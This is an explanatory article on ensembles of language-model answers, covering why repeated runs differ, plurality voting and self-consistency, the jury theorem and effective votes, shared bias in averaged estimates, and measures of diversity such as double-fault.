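# Diversity versus quality in ensembles of language-model answers

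## Asking a language model the same question many times

An ensemble of language-model answers is a set of answers to one question, from one or more models, together with a procedure for turning them into one final answer. The idea comes from ensemble learning, a branch of machine learning that combines several imperfect predictors in the hope that the combination makes fewer errors than its members do. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes language-model ensembles as a direct manifestation of ensemble learning. Examples include giving a chatbot the same hard maths problem ten times and keeping the most common answer, or sending the problem to models from three companies and having a fourth model read the replies.

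Neither scheme helps if the replies are all alike. But the usual ways of making replies differ also make some of them worse, and varied replies are harder to choose from. How much accuracy is worth giving up for variety depends on the source of the variety and the method of choosing among the replies.

Researchers classify ensembles by when they combine models. *MArgE* (2025), a paper on checking claims with several models, gives the usual three categories. The combining can happen before any model writes, when a router sends the question to one chosen model; during writing, when the models choose the text together as it is generated; or after writing. Whole answers can be compared only in the last case, because each model finishes its own answer first.

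### Why two runs differ

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software samples one, meaning it picks at random in proportion to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on all the preceding tokens, so one different token in the second sentence can lead to a different argument in the tenth.

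Temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, these stay the same at T = 1. They become about 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%.

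In theory, a model at temperature zero always gives the same answer to the same question. Commercial services do not, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. A server handles many users' requests in one batch. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The size of the batch changes the order, so a user's answer depends a little on how busy the server is.

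Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied but can add errors. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) measured this tradeoff on four open models, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two curves. On some questions, the model is always right at temperature zero and gets steadily worse as the temperature rises. On the others, it is always wrong at zero, improves up to a single peak and then declines. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question therefore doesn't know whether raising the temperature will help.

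Developers can no longer set the temperature on the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires them to remove the setting from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra cannot run without reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also instructs developers to omit it. To get varied answers, they can still rely on the provider's built-in randomness, reword the question, or use different models.

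A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and developers now train models to make it long. This matters for an ensemble because chance differences between answers have room to grow as the model reasons. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 open models of up to 20 billion parameters on maths, science and general-knowledge questions, with a prompt that asked for the answer first and a brief explanation afterwards. For the eleven models that complied, taking the most common of 30 answers instead of a single answer changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.0 points. The two that reasoned first anyway gained 7.2 and 2.8 points. This is limited evidence, because only two models reasoned first and they were also the strongest of the thirteen, but it fits the explanation that reasoning gives chance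 differences room to grow.

### Where the variety comes from

An attempt is one complete answer, including its reasoning, from one run of a model. A question's pool is all the attempts gathered for it before any selection.

The simplest way to build a pool of answers is to run the same model on the same prompt repeatedly and rely on random sampling for variety, but the results tend to disappoint. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) opens with the example of pressing a chatbot's regenerate button ten times, which produces ten distinct texts that often express much the same idea in slightly different words. The model generates each text without comparing it with the others, so two runs can easily produce the same idea.

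One can also change the prompt between runs. The mildest change is to reword the question or shuffle its answer options. A stronger one is to assign a strategy, such as using algebra or trying small cases, or a persona, such as a sceptical physicist or a school examiner, for the model to answer as. A persona can also make the attempt worse, and *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a comparison of voting and debate among small models, advises against giving them personas. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, counts giving each attempt different documents as a further source of variety.

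The most drastic change is to use different models, which different companies have trained on partly different data. Variety among answers from different models is called cross-model diversity, while variety among one model's attempts is called in-model diversity.

A single attempt can contain some variety. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) prompts one model to write at least two independent lines of reasoning wherever a step might benefit from them, then summarize the results. Reasoning models do something similar without being prompted to. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B shows a wider range of personalities and expertise than that of models that do not reason at length, and contains perspectives that disagree with one another more often. A pool of such attempts may gain less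 from personas, since each attempt already contains something like a discussion.

### Getting back to one answer

The simplest way to combine a pool is a plurality vote, which takes the most common answer even if fewer than half the attempts give it. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) imagine a model that answers a problem with 111 in 40% of runs, 1 in 25%, 2 in 20% and 702 in 15%. A vote over many attempts settles on 111, right or wrong, even though 60% of attempts give other answers. Voting is popular largely because it needs no further model and no extra text. Numerical estimates can be combined with an average or a median instead. Some schemes weight each vote by the confidence that the model reports, and *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites a comparison in which this did slightly better than plain voting once the researchers had corrected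 for the models' overconfidence.

A selector is any method that picks one attempt from the pool, such as a vote. Other selectors include a trained scorer, often called a reward model, which gives each attempt a number, and a judge model, which reads the attempts and names the best. Where one exists, an automatic check, such as running a program against its tests or passing a formal proof to a proof checker, is the best selector.

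In synthesis, a model reads several attempts and writes a new answer instead of picking one of them. The new answer can in principle be better than any of the attempts. *KARL* (2026), which describes an agent that looks up information to answer questions, reports that on one benchmark the answer synthesised from five attempts beat all five 23.7% of the time. Synthesis can also go against the majority. The combining prompt in *HeavySkill* (2026) includes a warning that the correct answer may come from very few of the attempts, or from none, in which case the model should work the problem out again.

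In a discussion, the models see one another's attempts and revise their own, usually for a few rounds, until they agree or a vote decides the answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that two rounds of revision among five copies of a model raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 34.1% to 61.9%. The initial prompt had demanded the answer up front, so much of the gain probably came from the models getting their first real chance to reason during revision.

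Most research has focused on this combining stage. *OPE* (2026), a paper on guiding attempts with different outlines, says that researchers have given comparatively little attention to producing the attempts.

### A pool of five

Suppose we ask a model five times how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 5, but not by both. Fifty are even, twenty are multiples of five, and ten are both, so the correct answer is 50, made up of forty even numbers and ten odd multiples of five. The model answers 60, 60, 50, 70 and 60. When it answers 60, it has missed the words "but not by both". When it answers 70, it has added fifty and twenty and counted the overlap twice.

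Quality is how often a single attempt from a given source, meaning one model with one prompt, is right on average. On this question it is one in five. Diversity is how much the attempts differ. One measure is the number of distinct answers, which is three here. Another is the number of pairs of attempts that disagree, which is seven out of ten. Attempts can also differ in their reasoning. Two of the attempts that answered 60 might have got there by different routes, one by listing numbers and the other by subtraction. That difference doesn't help a vote, because both attempts still give the same wrong answer. Accuracy improves when attempts fail in different ways or on different questions.

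The plurality vote returns 60, which is wrong, though the right answer was in the pool. To see how much this costs, one needs more than one question. Here is an invented test of ten, with five attempts at each:

| Number of questions | Right attempts out of five | Plurality vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | right | yes |
| 3 | 4 | right | yes |
| 1 | 2 (the other three agree) | wrong | yes |
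| 1 | 1 (the question above) | wrong | yes |
| 2 | 0 | wrong | no |

Thirty of the fifty attempts are right, so quality is 60%. The vote also gets 60%, so using five times the computing has not improved accuracy. But at least one attempt is right on eight of the ten questions. This share is called pass@N, here pass@5, and it is the score that a perfect selector would reach. The selection loss is the gap between pass@N and the accuracy of the chosen answers, here 20 points. The co-failure rate is the share of questions on which every attempt fails, here the remaining 20%. No selector can answer those questions correctly, but synthesis or discussion might, by producing an answer that was not in the pool.

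Pass@N, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, rises quickly with N. If a model solves a question one time in ten and the runs are independent, Pass@N is 1 − 0.9^N, or about 65% for ten attempts and 96% for thirty. Across a set of questions, it eventually levels off because the model has almost no chance of solving some of them. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports such a plateau, and also finds that different temperatures solve different hard problems, while easy problems are solved at all of them.

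Real selection losses can be as large as the invented one. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, a single attempt got 34.3% on GSM8K and pass@30 was 54.4%, but a plurality vote over the 30 attempts captured almost none of the difference. Across their five sets of questions, the gap between pass@30 and the vote ran from 4.8 to 20.1 points. They borrow a distinction from the psychologist Ivan Steiner, who in 1972 defined a disjunctive task as one where a group succeeds if some member finds the answer and the group then recognises it. Repeated sampling helps with finding the answer, but recognising it is a separate ability, and a vote only selects the most common answer.

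### What varied viewpoints should do, and what can go wrong

One hope is that independent mistakes cancel. In 1907 Francis Galton reported that a crowd's guesses of the weight of an ox scattered widely, but their median came within 0.8% of the truth. The other hope is that one member of the group will catch what the others miss. Komiyama and colleagues give an example from AIME 2025, a set of 30 American competition maths problems. With votes over very many attempts, the model GPT-OSS-20B scores 90.0% and a weaker one from Nvidia scores 73.0%, but the two voting together score 93.3%. The gain is only one extra problem, but it shows that a clearly worse model can improve the combined result.

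Variety among a model's answers may come from worse attempts. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026), which measures how much models' reasoning varies from run to run, finds that incorrect reasoning accounts for much of the variety, especially in base models, which have not had instruction training. Voting also discards a right answer that only a minority of attempts give. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised one model's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, pass@30 rose but the accuracy of the vote did not change, because the extra attempts had spread over wrong answers. With a perfect check instead of a vote, the same change would have improved the results.

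Poor attempts can also lower a model's accuracy when it reads them. Kim gave one model 200 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several sources. The model got 46.5% right alone, 41.5% when it had to work from three answers by weaker models, and 62.0% when it had to work from three answers by stronger models. A single answer from the stronger group raised its score to 55.3%, so more than half of the gain came from having one good attempt to read.

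### Questions without a single right answer

All of this assumes a question with one answer that someone can check. Extra variety is then useful only if it produces a right answer. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* tests this with a method that draws a large pool of texts, scores each for quality, and then favours sets whose members are both good and unlike one another. On GSM8K the sets became more diverse, but pass@K (the same measure as pass@N) stayed within 0.01 of its earlier value.

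On open-ended writing, the same method improved the trade-off between quality and diversity. Variety is part of what the user wants in these tasks; someone naming a café, for example, wants a varied list of suggestions. Similarly, if an English question to a database has two sensible readings, a good reply covers both. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) proposes a score for sets of answers, diversity coverage, which adds up the quality of all the distinct answers and divides by the total for the best possible set of the same size. Repeated or bad answers add nothing to the score.

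Whether two answers count as different depends on the use. To a programmer, three programs that sort a list by the same algorithm with different variable names are near-copies, though most of their lines may differ. For a poem, tone could matter more than content. Subjective questions have no answer key, so quality depends on the judge's taste. Voting is also of little use for essays because no two match, which is why *KARL* uses synthesis for its open-ended questions.

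## How votes and averages behave when attempts share errors

### Self-consistency

Researchers call a plurality vote over one model's repeated attempts self-consistency, a name from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). At the time, the usual way to make a model reason was to show it a few worked examples and have it write out its working, taking the most probable token at every step. Wang and colleagues kept the worked examples but sampled 40 attempts and took the most common final answer, ignoring the working. This raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K.

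The gain was larger for better models. Accuracy on the same problems rose from 60.1% to 78.0% for a version of GPT-3, while it rose from 4.1% to 7.3% for a 20-billion-parameter model. The gain was smaller on multiple-choice questions. PaLM gained 3.5 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

Wang and colleagues expected voting to work because a hard problem usually has several routes to its one right answer, while wrong attempts tend to make different mistakes and so seldom agree. How voting behaves depends almost entirely on whether this guess about the distribution of a model's errors holds.

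### The jury theorem

One justification for voting dates to 1785, when the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published what people now call the jury theorem. Suppose a jury decides between two options, every juror has the same probability p > 1/2 of choosing the right one, and the jurors make their mistakes independently. Then a majority of the jury is more likely to be right than any one juror, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the jury grows. With p at 60%, a majority is right 65% of the time with three jurors, 75% with eleven, and about 98% with 101. For N jurors, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most e^(−2N(p − 1/2)²), so it shrinks exponentially as N grows.

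If jurors vote independently and each is right 40% of the time, adding jurors makes the majority less accurate. A majority of three is right 35% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2%. If all the jurors repeat what they read in one newspaper, a majority of 101 is no more accurate than one juror.

Voting over language-model answers often doesn't require p to exceed one half, because many questions have more than two possible answers. An AIME answer, for example, is a whole number below 1,000, so the correct one can win with far less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread across many different numbers.

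### Effective votes

Independence is harder to come by. A model that misses the words "but not by both" in one run will often miss them in the next. Survey statisticians know a similar problem, since ten people from one street tell a pollster less than ten people from all over the country. The statistician Leslie Kish gave the standard discount in 1965:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation, across questions, between one attempt being right and another being right. The N attempts count as N independent votes when r is 0 and as a single vote when r is 1. For values in between, the effective number of votes can never exceed 1/r. With r at 0.5, ten attempts count as about 1.8 votes, and a million count as just under two.

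For repeated runs of one model, r has a simple form. Let p_k be the model's success rate on question k, and p the average of p_k over all the questions. Then:

r = Var(p_k) / (p(1 − p))

Two runs on question k are independent, so the chance that both are right is p_k². If success on one run were uncorrelated with success on another across questions, the average of p_k² over the questions would be p². The actual average minus p² is the variance of p_k. Dividing this by p(1 − p), the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, gives the correlation between runs.

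So r measures how much the difficulty of the questions varies for that model. It is 0 for a model that is right 60% of the time on every question, and 1 for a model that is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Running the second model again can't improve its accuracy. The runs don't influence one another in either case.

### Where a vote ends up

Once the question is fixed, the runs are independent, so the jury theorem applies to each question separately. As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. With enough attempts, the vote will almost certainly pick the model's most common answer to the question, whether or not it is correct. When that answer is wrong, adding attempts makes a wrong result more likely.

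An invented test has 100 questions of three kinds. On 50, attempts are right 90% of the time. On 30, attempts are right 40% of the time and no single wrong answer appears in more than 10% of attempts. On the last 20, 10% of attempts are right and 70% give the same wrong answer.

| Number of questions | Right attempts | Commonest wrong answer | Expected score, one attempt | Score, unlimited vote | Expected pass@8 |
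|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 10% at most | 45 | 50 | 50.0 |
| 30 | 40% | 10% | 12 | 30 | 29.5 |
| 20 | 10% | 70% | 2 | 0 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 59% | | 59 | 80 | 90.9 |

The vote scores 21 points higher than a single attempt. Eighteen of those points come from the 30 questions in the middle row, where the model is usually wrong but no single wrong answer is common enough to win the vote. The vote loses two points on the 20 questions with a popular wrong answer, because that answer outvotes the one attempt in ten that is right. Pass@8 is about 91% and would approach 100% with more attempts, since the model has some chance of answering each question correctly.

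The variance of p_k here is 0.107 and p(1 − p) is 0.242, so their ratio r is about 0.44. Eight attempts therefore give 1.95 effective votes, and adding more attempts cannot raise this above about 2.3.

That figure doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be, because r records only whether attempts are right or wrong, and a vote also depends on which wrong answers they give. On yes-or-no questions, three independent voters who are each right 59% of the time reach a right majority only 63% of the time, but the unlimited vote here gets 80%. If half of the attempts on each of the 30 middle questions gave the same wrong answer, the unlimited vote would drop to 50%, which is worse than a single attempt. The success rates would not change, so r, the effective votes and pass@8 would stay the same.

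Real models show the same mismatch. Komiyama and colleagues report how many of 85 attempts by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, were right on each AIME 2025 problem. Their counts give an r of about 0.46, so any number of attempts is worth at most about 2.2 independent votes. Yet voting over unlimited attempts raises accuracy from 74.4% for a single attempt to 90.0%.

The accuracy of a vote can also rise and then fall as attempts are added. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy, with attempts right 80% of the time, and the other half are near misses, with attempts right 45% of the time and giving the same wrong answer the rest of the time. One attempt scores 62.5%. A vote of eleven scores 68%, because it gets nearly all the easy questions right. A vote of 101 scores only 58%, because it gets more of the near misses wrong. With still more attempts, the score approaches 50%.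 Lingjiao Chen and colleagues described this pattern in 2024 and attributed it to the same mixture of easy and hard questions.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowers a model's chance of answering a question correctly. Two small models without reasoning training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, each made 64 attempts at the 198 graduate-level, four-option science questions in GPQA Diamond. Compared with a single attempt, voting lowered that chance on 57% of the questions for Qwen and 66% for Llama. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Most of the harm came on questions the model usually got wrong, where voting took away its small chance of being right. On a few questions, voting raised the chance by as much as 66 or 70 percentage points. Llama's accuracy on a single attempt was barely above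 the 25% expected from guessing, so Qwen is the better test.

Bahuguna also found that strong agreement among a model's attempts was weak evidence that the answer was right. On the 59 questions where at least three quarters of Qwen's attempts agreed, the agreed answer was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than its accuracy on questions where its attempts were split.

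### Thirty copies of a small model

The largest test of these formulas is the answer-first experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič. Teams of up to 30 identical copies of a model answered five sets of questions at a temperature of 0.4. These are averages over the 13 models:

| Questions | One attempt | Pass@30 | Change in the vote from 2 to 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 34.3% | 54.4% | +0.3 points |
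| GSM-Hard (the same with larger numbers) | 18.0% | 28.9% | +1.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 29.7% | 47.1% | +1.3 |
| MMLU-Hard (general knowledge) | 52.4% | 67.7% | +0.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.1% | 88.4% | +0.8 |

Pass@N rose by 5 to 20 points, but the vote gained almost nothing. One explanation is that votes simply settle on each model's most common answer. To test this, Fortuna and Bertalanič estimated how often each model gave each answer to each question, then predicted the vote at every team size by drawing at random from those frequencies. Over 650 combinations of model, question set and team size, the predictions missed the observed accuracy by about half a point on average, which strongly supports the explanation.

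The correlation r averaged 0.78, which is very high. For questions where an attempt can only be right or give one wrong answer, Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that a vote over unlimited attempts can change accuracy by at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). With p at 50% and r at 0.78, that is 11 points. The models reached only about 11% to 21% of this limit. A high r therefore means that a vote can gain little on questions of this kind. A middling r, like the one in the invented test, is compatible with a large gain or a loss.

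These results may carry over only partly to other models, because the models tested were small and were asked to answer before reasoning, which keeps their attempts alike and lowers accuracy. They average 29.7% on MATH-500, where 2025 reasoning models score 88% or more on a single attempt. The two models that reasoned first despite the format gained from voting, and their average r was lower, at 0.66 against 0.81 for the others. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test the other eleven with reasoning first. They say the size of the ceiling is specific to this format but the mechanism is not, which seems right because the mechanism follows from the arithmetic of repeated independent draws.

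### What voting adds for reasoning models

Reasoning models gain more. Komiyama and colleagues collected at least 80 attempts per question from each of 11 open reasoning models, enough to estimate what an unlimited vote would score. Four of the models, all from 2025, are typical. Each cell gives the score of one attempt and then that of the unlimited vote:

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
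|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4% → 90.0% | 64.2% → 72.2% | 92.8% → 96.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3% → 83.3% | 65.8% → 72.7% | 87.8% → 94.4% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 62.7% → 76.7% | 66.1% → 69.2% | 94.5% → 96.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 85.8% → 90.0% | 72.0% → 73.2% | 95.4% → 96.0% |

Across all the models Komiyama and colleagues ran, the gain was 4 to 23 points on AIME 2025, 1 to 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.3 to 6.6 points on MATH-500. Each of the 30 AIME problems is worth 3.3 points. They also dropped answers their software could not read, which they say benefits some of the weaker models.

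The large gains on AIME probably owe a lot to its answer format, which lets wrong attempts spread across many different answers. On problem 13, the right answer won the vote even though only 17 of GPT-OSS-20B's 85 attempts were right. On problem 15, none of the 85 was right, so voting could not have helped. GPQA Diamond questions have only four options, so a model's wrong attempts fall on at most three answers and often agree.

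Much of the gain from voting comes from the first few attempts. With five attempts by GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, a vote scored 85.4%, while picking one of the five at random scored 76.3% and pass@5 was 91.0%. On GPQA Diamond, the vote scored 70.1%, random picking 67.7% and pass@5 86.0%. The gap between the vote and pass@5 on GPQA Diamond overstates how much a better selector could gain, because five blind guesses among four options include the right one 76% of the time.

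Komiyama and colleagues also vary the number of attempts by question. After each new attempt, their method estimates the odds that the leading answer is the model's most common one, and it stops when the odds pass a threshold. On MATH-500, an average of three attempts per question did as well as a fixed ten, and an average of about ten did as well as a fixed hundred. The number of attempts needed grows roughly with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the probabilities of the two most common answers. Separating answers with probabilities of 45% and 40% therefore takes about a hundred times as many attempts as separating 70% and 20%. The method finds the model's most common answer with fewer attempts, but it doesn't make that answer more likely to be correct.

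Reasoning has a drawback for voting too. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, with reasoning mode on and off, so each comparison used the same network. With reasoning on, two wrong attempts at a question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons over five benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51%.

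On its own, that should make voting worse. But reasoning also made the models more accurate. On average, it cut the share of questions on which fewer than half of eight attempts were right from 37% to 14%. On questions the models mostly got right, voting gave a wrong answer at most 0.2% of the time.

The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting over eight attempts added 1.1 points for the four reasoning models in Althoubi's study and 3.5 points for the four non-reasoning models. The reasoning models started much closer to 100%, and each group closed a quarter of its remaining gap. On the other four benchmarks, where scores were further from 100%, the reasoning models closed 16% of the gap and the others 9%. Althoubi also tested for a direct penalty from matching errors but found only a weak hint of one, because the reasoning models left too few hard questions to measure it on.

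Strong models gain even less from extra attempts on old tests. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of MATH-500 problems with one attempt, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen, at about fifteen times the cost. The first two extra attempts gave most of the improvement. The study was small, the whole improvement was a handful of problems, and another model picked the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. Loo also reports that the smaller Flash-Lite model's accuracy fell slightly beyond 15 attempts, but that test used only 250 questions, so the drop could easily be chance.

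*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) reports much larger changes on 100 GSM8K problems. GPT-5.2 rose from 78% to 90% with five votes, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 78% to 74.3%. These numbers deserve little weight because 78% on grade-school maths is implausibly low for either model, and the limit of 1,024 tokens per attempt may have cut some answers short.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, provide better evidence for harder questions. They gave three open reasoning models 150 problems from mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. A vote over 16 attempts was right 78.4% of the time, and the pool of attempts contained the right answer 87.7% of the time, so the selection loss was 9.3 points. When the vote was wrong, the pool contained the right answer in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect selector would have failed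 in the other 57%.

Ma and Zhang then drew eight more attempts from the same model and replaced the winning answer only if at least five of the new attempts agreed on a different one. This hardly ever happened, and it never happened when they required seven. The new attempts usually confirmed the original winner. When that winner was wrong, they mostly failed to agree on any answer.

### Averaging numerical estimates

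In an average, an estimate that is too high can cancel one that is too low, which makes averaging look safer than voting. Whether the errors cancel depends on where they are centred.

Split the error of each estimate into two parts. The bias, b, is the model's average error on that question, which all its attempts share. The rest is scatter, the amount by which one attempt happens to differ from the model's average. If the attempts are independent, the average of N of them has:

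expected squared error = b² + variance of the scatter / N

More attempts shrink the second term towards zero but do not change the first. Galton's crowd did well because its members' biases differed and largely cancelled. Copies of one model have the same bias, so averaging their answers does not remove it.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can easily look up. Because the answers range over many powers of ten, the researchers measured errors in orders of magnitude. An estimate ten times too high has an error of +1, and one ten times too low has −1. Averaging on this scale means taking the geometric mean of the estimates.

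The typical bias on a question was about 2 orders of magnitude, and the scatter between attempts was about 0.75 orders of magnitude. A single estimate therefore has an expected squared error of 4 + 0.56 = 4.56, and the average of thirty has 4 + 0.02 = 4.02. Averaging thirty attempts thus reduces the error from a factor of about 137 to a factor of about 100. Across the ten models in this part of the study, bias made up about 87% of the squared error on average. The share of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth rose from 31.6% for one attempt to 33.4% for the average of thirty.

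At least one of the thirty attempts was within a factor of ten of the correct answer on 57.3% of the problems, but averaging cannot identify the good estimate. Raising the temperature increased the scatter by 30% to 70% and barely changed accuracy, because the attempts spread more widely around the same wrong number.

Some answers in the key are plainly wrong. One gives a person about 2 × 10^90 ancestors, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the 144 problems on which the models' median estimate differed from the key by more than a factor of 1,000. Accuracy rose throughout, but bias still made up 82% of the squared error.

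*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), a later study by the same two researchers, addressed the possibility that the answer-first prompt was to blame here as well. It tested 15 models of up to 72 billion parameters with prompts that asked for explicit reasoning, though with the models' built-in reasoning modes switched off. Averaging helped even less. Error shared by all of a model's attempts at a question accounted for a median of 91% of the variance in its errors, and teams of thirty reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single attempt. If the attempts had been free of bias on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

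The attempts in that study were independent in the ordinary sense, since the errors of two copies in a team had almost no correlation once the researchers subtracted the average error on each question. Averaging still failed because the thirty estimates, though independent of one another, were centred on the wrong number.

Replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the extreme estimates, does not remove a shared bias. If every estimate shifts up by the same amount, the mean, median and trimmed mean all shift up by that amount.

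All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at around two million, but this pattern explained a median of only 17% of the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a correction using questions with known answers. It removed each model's overall tendency to guess too high or too low, but not the errors specific to each question.

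## How diversity is measured and what the measures predict

### An exact formula for averages

Averaging thirty copies of a model barely improved its numerical estimates, because the copies were all off in the same direction. An exact formula gives the value of disagreement in such averages. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, published it in 1995 for groups of small neural networks, but it holds for any set of numerical estimates:

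squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread

The spread is the average squared distance between each member's estimate and the group's average. Suppose the true value is 100 and three members guess 90, 105 and 120. Their average is 105, which has a squared error of 25. The members' squared errors are 100, 25 and 400, which average 175, and the spread is 150. Subtracting the spread from the members' average squared error gives the group's squared error, 25.

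The formula works because each member's error is the group's error plus the member's difference from the group's average. Squaring that sum produces a cross term, which disappears when averaged over the members because their differences from the average add up to zero.

Since the spread is never negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the members' average squared error. The spread can be computed without knowing the true value. A large spread reliably indicates error, because the members' average squared error must be at least as big, but members with a small spread may still agree on a wrong number. Krogh and Vedelsby used the spread to choose training examples. From 800 random candidates, they repeatedly picked the one on which five networks disagreed most, and the networks learned a simple test function with clearly less error than when the examples were random.

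The formula compares the group with its average member, not its best one. In the example, the member that guessed 105 had the same error as the group. More spread also doesn't necessarily reduce the group's error. If the guesses are 60, 105 and 150, the spread rises from 150 to 1,350, but the members' average squared error rises by the same amount, from 175 to 1,375, so the group's error is still 25.

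### Why votes have no such formula

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends the formula to several other ways of scoring numbers and probabilities, as long as the rule for combining the members suits the score. It also proves that no such formula can exist for right-or-wrong scoring, because under any combining rule, the difference between the members' average error rate and the ensemble's error rate depends on the correct answer.

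For example, three voters might answer a yes-or-no question, two with yes and one with no. If the correct answer is yes, the voters' average error rate is one third and the majority is right. If the correct answer is no, their average error rate is two thirds and the majority is wrong. The voters disagree by the same amount in both cases, but majority voting lowers the error in the first and raises it in the second.

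Low correlation between voters doesn't guarantee an accurate majority vote either. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) gives an example in which three voters each answer 18 of 30 questions correctly, or 60%. All three are right on 7 questions, exactly two are right on 10, and only one is right on the other 13. On average, one voter in a pair is right and the other wrong on 51% of the questions, slightly more than the 48% expected from independent voters. Yet the majority is right on only 17 questions, or 57%, compared with an expected 65% for three independent voters. Every question has at least one correct answer among the three, so a perfect selector would score 100%.

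Three voters that are each right 60% of the time can produce a majority that is right anywhere from 40% to 90% of the time, depending on how their right answers overlap. The majority does best when exactly two voters are right on each question it gets right, because a third right vote doesn't change the result and a single one isn't a majority.

Kuncheva and Whitaker then tested ten proposed measures of diversity using rank correlation, which shows how closely two orderings match on a scale from −1 to +1. In artificial teams with equally accurate members and about equally related pairs, every measure had a rank correlation of at least 0.94, ignoring sign, with the vote's gain over the best member. They also built 14,700 teams of three from real breast-cancer data, without controlling accuracy or relatedness. There the strongest correlation for a majority vote was 0.38, and they judged the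 measures to have no useful predictive value. The gains in that data were small and therefore hard to predict, but people who combine real models can't fix their accuracies or correlations in advance either.

### Counting right and wrong answers in pairs

Many of these measures start from a table of how often two models are right and wrong together. Here is an invented one for 100 questions:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
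|---|---|---|
| First model right | 60 | 20 |
| First model wrong | 10 | 10 |

In an example with two models, the first answers 80% of questions correctly and the second 70%. Disagreement is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, here 30%. Double-fault is the share on which both are wrong, here 10%. Their sum, 40%, is the share on which at least one model is wrong. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) calls this sum strict diversity.

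Strict diversity has an odd property. The first model's error rate is 20% and the second's is 30%. Adding them counts each question that both miss twice, so subtracting double-fault once gives the share on which at least one is wrong:

strict diversity = 2 × (1 − mean accuracy) − double-fault

With a mean accuracy of 75%, strict diversity is 50% − 10% = 40%. Under this formula, using worse models can by itself raise strict diversity. For example, two models that get every question wrong have a strict diversity of 100%.

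Double-fault has the opposite bias, because more accurate models have fewer failures to share. This helps explain why it sometimes looks like the best measure. In one of Kuncheva and Whitaker's experiments, its rank correlation with majority-vote accuracy was −0.95, whereas the average across all their measures and combining methods was 0.29.

For three voters, double-fault leads to an exact formula for the gain from voting. Let B be the accuracy of the best member, D the average double-fault over the three pairs, and F the co-failure rate, the share of questions on which all three are wrong. The vote fails when two or three members are wrong. Adding up double-fault over the three pairs gives 3D, which counts a question that two members miss once and a question that all three miss three times. Taking away 2F leaves each failed question counted once, so the vote is right on 1 − 3D + 2F of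 the questions and:

gain over the best member = 1 − B − 3D + 2F

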